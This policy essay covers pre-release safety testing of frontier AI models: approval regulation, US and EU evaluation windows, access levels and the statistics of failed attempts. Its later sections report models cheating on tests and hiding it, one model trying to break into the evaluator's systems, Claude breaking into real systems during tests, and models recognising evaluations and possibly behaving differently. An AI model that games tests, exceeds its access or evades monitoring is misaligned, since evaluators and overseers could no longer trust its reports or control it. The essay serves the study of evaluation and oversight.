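Carpenter and Ezell examine whether a government could license advanced AI models as it licenses drugs, which is a broader question than accelerated approval. They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. Companies take the tests seriously because the regulator can refuse approval, and the tests give the regulator evidence to justify a refusal.

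This works for drugs partly because of conditions that took most of a century to develop. A drug is an identifiable molecule, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Companies register their trials, and health insurers are reluctant to pay for unapproved treatments, so it is hard to develop and sell a drug in secret. Researchers have also studied the common harms for decades and can estimate how likely they are.

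AI models are harder to define than drugs. Developers and users can change what a model does by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval, and whether test results for one version apply to another. If a model's weights are open, the regulator may not know that a new version exists.

The harms are also deeply uncertain. Evaluators can describe some of them but cannot put a probability on them, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests for dangerous AI behaviour with the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They add that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

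AI risks may also spread beyond the company that built a model and the country that regulates it. A drug that fails its trials poses little danger in storage, but thieves could copy an unreleased model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some approvals should come before training begins. Strict rules in one country would achieve less if developers could work freely in another.

Finally, one company may train a model, another may alter it, and a third may build it into a product. The later companies often lack the original developer's expertise and information, and regulators have more trouble checking on them when the weights are public.

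Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators rely on, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. For example, training a leading model takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice an unreported attempt. That would help a regulator find the original developer, but would not help much with people who modify published weights, because modifying weights takes far less computing power.

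One proposal is for governments to regulate AI in stages, as happened with drugs, starting with lighter rules such as registration and reporting. Regulators could then use shared incident records and more standardised tests to learn which harms they can measure. In the United States, the 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale but not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Europe long had looser standards but later moved towards the American ones, so strict rules in one place do not always lead other countries to compete by offering weaker ones.

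This history is less reassuring for open weights. Drug officials could learn from their mistakes because they had the power from the start to remove a bad product. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning step by step may fail if the most severe harms come early and are hard to escape. Registration, incident reports and better tests would still be useful for open-weight models, but they cannot replace deciding before publication whether to release a model.

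### The 2026 dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The idea reached the White House after Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which developers would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". It was unclear whether he meant that testing would be compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

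Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Mitchell (2026) reported in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* that some officials wanted aggressive vetting while others preferred a light touch. Trump postponed an executive order for a voluntary version on 21 May, saying it might hinder America's lead over China, and signed a revised order on 2 June. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models.

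Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, opposes compulsory approval. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he argues that AI models are closer to speech than to drugs, and that American law generally punishes harmful speech after publication instead of requiring permission beforehand. He notes an exception for former national security officials, who must submit their books for review, which has caused years of disputes over delays. But the government reviews those books because publishing a secret is irreversible. Releasing model weights is irreversible too, so the exception is more relevant to open models than the general rule is.

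Castro also warns that government reviews are slow, citing aircraft safety reviews that take five to nine years. A review that slow would stop most AI releases, whether open or hosted. A short review that applied only to publishing weights would do much less damage, because the developer could sell hosted access during it.

His point about foreign models is harder to answer, because American rules would not stop developers abroad from publishing weights, and Chinese companies already publish some of the strongest open models. A US veto could achieve little when a similar model is already openly available. It could matter if an American developer wanted to publish a model well ahead of the existing open ones, because a delay would give defenders more time to prepare.

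Like Castro, the Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval, but it considers the White House's informal process worse. It argues that a system Congress set up would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. With Fable 5, the government acted on verbal evidence under a power the industry had not expected it to use. In August the White House said it would not publish its framework for vetting models, and Forlini (2026) reported that only participating companies would know the details. This secrecy is a particular problem for developers of open models. Anthropic could negotiate and relaunch Fable 5 with changes, but a developer that has already published its weights cannot make them meet a standard it learns about later.

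The think tank Third Way also objects to unpredictable decisions but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for compulsory vetting by CAISI or government-licensed private auditors. He would give trusted defenders access first and increase CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to at least $100 million. He accepts that a government reviewer might be slow or open to political pressure, and that auditors paid by the companies they check might approve models too easily.

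Sexton also says that decisions to block or release a model should be temporary and "reversible to whatever extent possible". He does not discuss open weights, but his principle favours a temporary ban on publishing them over permission to publish, because a government can lift a ban if later tests are reassuring but cannot undo publication. Even a few months' delay can erase a developer's lead, so any such system would need deadlines and a right of appeal.

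Congress had not settled the question by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace of 2026, developers would release several more generations of open-weight models in that time.

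## How much time and access evaluators get before release

Outside evaluators usually get between three working days and three weeks with a leading model before its developer releases it. Under European Union guidance, they should get at least 20 business days, while the United States relies on voluntary agreements. The type of access also matters, because a week spent examining a model's inner workings can reveal things that a month of querying it would miss.

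### Published evaluation windows

An evaluation window runs from an evaluator's first access to the date its findings are due. Developers disclose some windows in system cards, the documents published with a model that describe its tests, and evaluators disclose others in their own reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the windows published up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so entries may contain errors. The table lists the most recent windows and adds Kimi K3's, using the dates in the British and American assessment.

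| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | 7 days from hosted launch to report |

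METR is a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own, and SecureBio tests whether models can help people develop biological weapons. Every model in the table except Kimi K3 is available only as a hosted service.

The reported length of an evaluation depends on what is counted. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results three weeks later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR first had access. For the earlier models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days of work and METR reported three weeks. Setup also takes up part of the available time. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5 but could be sure of spending only two or three days of it attacking the model.

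Evaluators may now get less time before release than they used to. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024, but they were testing a series of unfinished versions, and many developers have never published how long testers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators typically get days instead of weeks, and gives one week for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic called the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice".

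Developers of open-weight models have disclosed much less, and miclchen lists no evaluation windows for them. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before the weights were due to be released. But CAISI's fuller study of GLM-5.2 and the detailed outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared only after those models' planned release dates.

Some open-weight developers launch a hosted version first, which gives evaluators a few days to test the model before the weights are released. Unless the developer arranges better access, evaluators test as ordinary customers. The provider's filters may then hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent evaluators from repeating a test often enough.

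### Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic recorded this in the system card.

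Apollo's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps explain why it might want new experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown low rates of deception, but Charnock and colleagues note Apollo's concern that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Repeating the same tests on a newer model would not resolve that concern.

Readers learned more from the refusal than they would have from a hurried report, since many of them would have taken a short report with no bad findings as reassurance. But the refusal did not oblige Anthropic to wait, and Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received the second version. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, which gives them a reason to produce a report even when they doubt its value. They probably have such doubts more often than they formally refuse.

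### Access to the model, to information and to time

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how much time it has.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its answers, and sometimes also the reasoning it writes before answering. The developer can make this access more useful by switching off the model's filters or supplying a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Otherwise, the evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

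Grey-box access also gives evaluators some access to the model's workings. They may be able to fine-tune the model on their own data, or see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities can reveal that such a rare answer was possible even if it never appeared.

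White-box access lets evaluators examine every part of a model, including the values it computes internally as it works. They can alter those values directly or look for signs of abilities that the model does not show in its answers. Charnock and colleagues report that this kind of access to open models has revealed harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting missed, but they found no case of a developer giving it to outside evaluators for a closed model.

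Evaluators' access can include information about the training data, the tools and instructions the model will have in use, and the developer's test results and safeguards. Evaluators who know a model's standing instructions, for example, can tell whether it failed to answer a dangerous question because it was unable to or because the instructions forbade it. Even a little information can help. For one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

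The time evaluators have limits how much of their access they can use. In three weeks or less, they can run existing tests and try basic attacks, but they usually cannot design new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. A team with three days can make little use of a large set of internal reports. Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since evaluators with log-probabilities need fewer attempts to get a firm result, but it cannot fully replace time because the more complicated methods take longer to use.

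### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. Access Level 1 (AL1) provides basic information and black-box access, including a helpful-only version of the model and the ability to turn filters off. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, and they suggest it for models with a significant jump in ability. AL3 adds full white-box access and the developer's complete internal test reports, and they suggest it for the largest jumps in ability or when a release decision depends on the results.

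AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more. Every window in the table is too short for even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now, using safeguards that other industries already use for outside audits. They based the levels on published information, so some evaluators may have had better access than anyone has disclosed.

Once an open-weight model is released, everyone who downloads it gets the model access that AL3 reserves for the most serious evaluations. Evaluators who have only black-box access before release can do less with the model than any member of the public can soon afterwards. Charnock and colleagues make the narrower point that fine-tuning access is especially valuable when users will be able to modify the model. AL2 is therefore a sensible minimum for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, even if AL1 would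 be enough for a hosted model of the same strength.

### What the European rules ask for

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. An appendix describes at least 20 business days of evaluation time as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number for substantially new systems.

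The Code also requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels to help specify it. In their interpretation, evaluators need enough access to judge how attackers could bypass a model's safeguards, which often means being able to fine-tune it.

Developers released every model in the table after the Code appeared, and the short windows show that four weeks had not become normal practice by the middle of 2026. They do not prove that any signatory broke the Code, because the 20-day figure applies to "most" cases and the table covers only some of the evaluators who worked on each model.

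Powerful models are still subject to testing in Europe if their weights are published. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but this exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable ones. A signatory that plans to publish such a model should therefore give evaluators as much time as it would for a hosted one.

### The voluntary review in the United States

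By May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). President Trump's June order created a further voluntary review focused on models' hacking ability. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft of the order would have required a 90-day review.

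Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that under the signed order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners". This is a maximum, whereas the European figure is a minimum, so a developer that gave the government three days would be within the American limit. The two figures are almost the same length, since 30 calendar days contain about 21 business days.

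The White House showed companies its plan for the review on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the plan covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models.

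*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials had told companies they might add open-weight models to the framework. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the leading closed ones. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the government had still not published the framework and that it remained unclear which models it covered. Outsiders therefore could not check the text to see whether open models had been added.

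MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense. During a security test, a mistake by the company running it let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt the newer model from the same scrutiny.

Users can easily strip out an open model's safeguards, which is a reason to test the model more thoroughly before release. Evaluators also measure what a model can do, and removing its safeguards leaves that ability in place. This answers the objection that reviewing open models is pointless better than MacCarthy's reply that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. That reply understates the difference, since only a hosted model's provider can block such attempts.

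Even if the review included open models, it would still leave a gap because it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. A source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Bills before Congress

A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make testing compulsory through an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Under the U.S. Senate text, a developer that released an advanced system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban on release applies to developers that don't take part or hand over the required information, so a bad test result would not by itself trigger it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation in September 2026.

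The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) went further towards judging the results. It defined protection against catastrophe as acceptable if it ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, describes a power to suspend a model's development or release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill before Congress in December sets no binding federal safety standards. If Congress instead chose the compulsory approval in the MONITOR Act, someone would have to decide what happens when a review runs late.

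### When the deadline passes before the tests are finished

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to let a developer release its model if CAISI has not finished by the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

Suppose an agency has two teams, and each needs 20 business days to test a model. In a year of 250 working days, they can test 25 models. If developers submit 40, the deadline will pass for the other 15, and their developers can release them without a finding, even if they are dangerous. The agency could test even fewer than 25, because companies tend to release models in clusters, which would leave the teams idle in some weeks and with too many models to test in others.

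A deadline like this also gives the developer a reason to delay. If the evaluation period starts when the developer submits a model, every day the developer takes to arrange access or answer questions leaves one less day for testing. Lawmakers could address this by starting the period only once the evaluators have a working model and the documents they asked for.

They could also reverse the rule, so that a developer must wait until the tests are finished. The agency's backlog would then delay the developer, who would have a reason to support a larger budget for the agency. But an agency could block a model by doing nothing, either because it lacks staff or because it is under political pressure. That risk is easier to accept if the developer can still offer hosted access.

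The Institute for Security and Technology says CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release before the requirement could be effective. It adds that government testing could be quicker and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. That count is too low for open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese companies outside that group.

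### Why developers keep windows short

Developers have security reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator can use a model's log-probabilities to work out details of its size and design. Leaked records of successful attacks on safeguards would help criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry technical knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts that log their activity.

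An open-weight developer has less to protect, because anyone will be able to study the model's size and design once the weights are out. It still has good reason to guard its training data and any records of successful attacks. It also has to prevent evaluators from leaking the weights, because a leak would amount to releasing the model before anyone had decided to.

Working with evaluators takes staff time. Someone at the company has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. Standard terms and a single contact person would help, though small developers would probably still find the work harder to staff than large ones.

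Competition is the hardest reason for short evaluations to overcome. Giving evaluators twenty business days with the finished version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have added four weeks to its 64-day lag. Evaluators can save time by preparing their tests on an unfinished version, but the model may change before release. METR, for instance, tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. In August, the White House encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. For open-weight models, evaluators should at least repeat their most important tests on the exact version the developer will publish.

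A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to wait, but an American rule would not bind Moonshot AI or Z.ai. A developer acting alone can still reduce that disadvantage by launching a hosted version first. Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model's hosted launch. If it had planned to wait four weeks and given evaluators more access than customers get, they would have had their 20 business days before the irreversible release of the weights.

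## What a short evaluation can and cannot show

An evaluator can prove that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do so once. Proving that it cannot would require trying every prompt, tool and amount of computing power that a future user might use, which nobody could do in 20 business days or even 200. Short evaluations are therefore better at finding dangers than at ruling them out, which is a serious limitation when a developer is about to publish weights.

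### What a success or a failure proves

Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs, which showed that it could carry out the whole simulated attack but gave only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

A model that fails a run may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, misread the instructions, lacked a tool that a real attacker would have, or faced a task that nobody could solve. Until evaluators rule out those other causes, the best result they have seen shows only the minimum the model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies this reasoning to token limits and calls a model's score "a lower bound" if it is still rising when the test stops.

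A test can also be too easy to show a model's limits. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks takes a human 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks almost every time, so AISI's upper limit on their ability is very uncertain.

The table ranks claims about a dangerous ability from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a short test support it? |
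|---|---|---|
| The model did this task | One success that evaluators have checked | Yes |
| It succeeds at about this rate in these conditions | Repeated attempts | Yes, with a margin of error |
| It is better or worse at these tasks than a released model | Both models tested in the same way | Usually |
| It rarely succeeds at this task in these conditions | Many independent failures | Only down to a rate set by the number of attempts |
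| It cannot do tasks of this kind | Varied tasks, strong elicitation, and scores that stop rising with more effort | Rarely |
| No user could do this with it | Knowledge of every future method, tool and alteration | No |

The reassuring claims are in the lower half. In a report, one claim can easily turn into the next, so that "the model failed in ten runs" becomes "the model cannot do this" by the time it reaches the person deciding on the release.

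### How to spend the window

Evaluators should start by writing down the claim they will test and the result that would count against release. Ten days is too short to find out whether a model is "dangerous", but it may be long enough to test whether the model succeeds at a particular attack in fewer than one in 100 attempts, with 50 million tokens per attempt. About 300 attempts without a success would support that claim.

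Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to score awkward cases, such as cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

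An evaluator who chose the scoring rule after seeing those numbers could have defended almost any conclusion. ChemoCentryx had the same freedom when its staff reassessed patients in the Tavneos trial after learning who had taken the drug.

The threshold should also leave room for error. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. If a success rate of 5% would be alarming, a measured rate of 4% after a hurried test should not count as a pass.

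Next, evaluators should run a comparable released model through the same tasks. If it does much worse than its known results, the test set-up is probably at fault. The comparison also shows how much the new model would add to what people can already download. Evaluators should test both models at the same token limits, preferably more than one, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. They also need more than a handful of tasks, because newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks in the sets AISI examined.

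Evaluators should start with the tasks whose results could change the release decision. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with cheap tests in which failure is informative, and moving to more demanding ones if the model passes or the result is unclear. They illustrate this with three tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains the flaw, so the test is cheap and easier than a real attack. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but a success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and seems to be the most expensive.

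This order saves time with weak models, but a model that fails one screening task might still pass the realistic test. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading models can excel at difficult tasks and still fail at some simpler ones, so evaluators should use several screening tasks before they trust a failure. A model near the frontier will probably pass the screening anyway, so evaluators would do better to start with the realistic test. One success there shows that the model has the ability, and they can spend the remaining days on something else.

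Finally, evaluators need time to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each attempt. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it in some runs. One hacking task was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. The model attempting it kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have recorded a failure and taken it as a sign of weakness.

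Evaluators need to check what a model did rather than rely on its own account, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and less than half the time said that it was wrong. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published results, and warns that faster releases could leave evaluators without time for this.

Anthropic missed a serious incident when it searched quickly for a similar fault. An outside partner had built hacking tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. In July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts so that it could disclose any incidents quickly, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A later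 scan of some 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

With ten working days, evaluators could sensibly spend one day getting the comparison model working, six running attempts, and three reading transcripts and rerunning attempts whose failures were doubtful. They would have to write the tasks before the ten days began.

### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose that evaluators follow this plan and make 60 independent attempts at one dangerous task. All 60 fail, and the transcripts show nothing wrong with the set-up. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The evaluators want the largest value of *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

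(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 4.9% per attempt, or roughly three divided by the number of attempts. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 4%.

A rate of 4.9% may sound low, but someone who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they like. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

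1 − (1 − 0.049)^100 ≈ 0.99

Even after 60 failures, the model could still have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once for a user who tried 100 times. That is the worst case consistent with the evidence, and the real danger may be much smaller.

To keep that user's chance of success below 5%, the success rate per attempt, *p*, would have to be below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. Showing this with the same confidence takes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or about 5,840, attempts without a success. Evaluators could run many of them in parallel, so money may be a tighter limit than time. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, and at that price the attempts would cost about $270,000. A government institute could afford that for one task, but probably not for every task of concern, and someone would still have to check the transcripts.

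Even 5,840 failed attempts would be evidence only about the methods the evaluators used. If a better prompt or a tool missing from the tests would raise the success rate to 20%, those attempts would not show it.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the evaluators tried 12 combinations of prompts and tools five times each, and attempts with the same combination always succeed or fail together. The 60 attempts then provide only as much information as 12 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to 22%.

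The task may also be unrepresentative. A model that fails to exploit one flaw in a browser might easily exploit another, and criminals can choose targets it can exploit. More attempts at the same task don't fix this, so evaluators with a fixed number of attempts have to choose between measuring one task precisely and learning a little about many.

### What more time, tools and attempts have revealed

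Evaluators have good evidence that low token limits hide real abilities, especially in hacking. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular concluded that they need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI later found that models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with at least ten million tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

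Token limits can have a large effect on headline results. AISI measures a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate for the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take a model more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

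Some of the methods that produce these gains are simple enough to use in a short evaluation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes three. Researchers gave models five million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to 1,000 times the usual amount. When a model's working memory filled up, it summarized its earlier work and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers, revising its approach each time. Allowing repeated answers is realistic for hacking, where an attacker often learns at once whether an attempt has worked, but less realistic for laboratory work, where a failed experiment can waste weeks.

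Extra computing power does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If evaluators run a few tasks at steadily higher limits and the scores level off, a failure is stronger evidence that the model cannot do the task than if the scores are still climbing. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that shows whether scores level off on a given test. Even if scores level off with one set of tools, better tools might raise them.

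Charnock and colleagues note that longer access also reduces the number of harmless models that look dangerous. A few weeks of access can leave wide uncertainty even about the tasks a model succeeds at. METR had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

### From test scores to harm

Better elicitation makes a score more accurate, but the score is still only a proxy for harm. Mougan and colleagues suggest four checks on whether a test is informative. The test should be realistic, with the incomplete information and human defenders that a real attacker would face. It should be sensitive enough to register changes in ability, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails. It should also be specific to the harm in question and follow good measurement practice.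 Their three hacking tests all leave out some kinds of attack, such as breaking codes, so a model that does badly on all three could still be useful to hackers.

Researchers can estimate real harm more closely by testing people instead of models. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. Such studies matter most in biology, where a model can answer exam questions about a virus but a person has to do the laboratory work.

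*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, with novices in a secure laboratory in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models or only the internet for five tasks. Together the tasks resembled reverse genetics, in which scientists alter an organism's genes to study the effects. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the researchers registered their plan before the participants started.

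A trial like this measures whether a beginner can turn advice into working experiments, which no question set can do. But even without the time needed to recruit participants and get ethical approval, eight weeks is longer than any recent evaluation window that developers have disclosed. The trial's report on models from mid-2025 came out in February 2026, after the developers had released successors. Uplift trials are therefore more useful for checking whether quicker tests predict human performance than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

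Computer-based studies avoid the laboratory but can still be slow. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer tasks, typically one each. A study this small can detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one. Because it is computer-based, it also cannot show whether anyone could do laboratory work such as growing cells.

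Even a precise estimate of uplift does not settle whether a model is too dangerous. If a model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 15%, someone would still have to decide whether that increase was acceptable. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out international research priorities, therefore calls for uplift studies together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

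The *International AI Safety Report* says that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was a reasonable response for hosted models, but extra safeguards do much less for open-weight models.

### Models that recognise tests

Short evaluations rely on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to take for granted. On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release testing. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

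The 96% figure is the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested. It does not show that the model behaved differently in those runs, or that it would behave badly in ordinary use. For more direct evidence, Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal workings for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices changed, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test would need the opposite correction from one that becomes more reckless.

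Evaluators often check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it knows it is being tested, but much of that recognition may never appear there. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Newer models can also do more thinking without writing it down. AISI found that, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

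Open-weight models recognise tests too, at least in a limited sense. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 of them and found that internal signals separating tests from ordinary use grew stronger with model size. The researchers left out the Qwen family, which did not follow the pattern, and the largest model had 70 billion weights, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Finding such a signal also does not prove that the model acts on it, but anyone with the weights can investigate this by strengthening or weakening the signal and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

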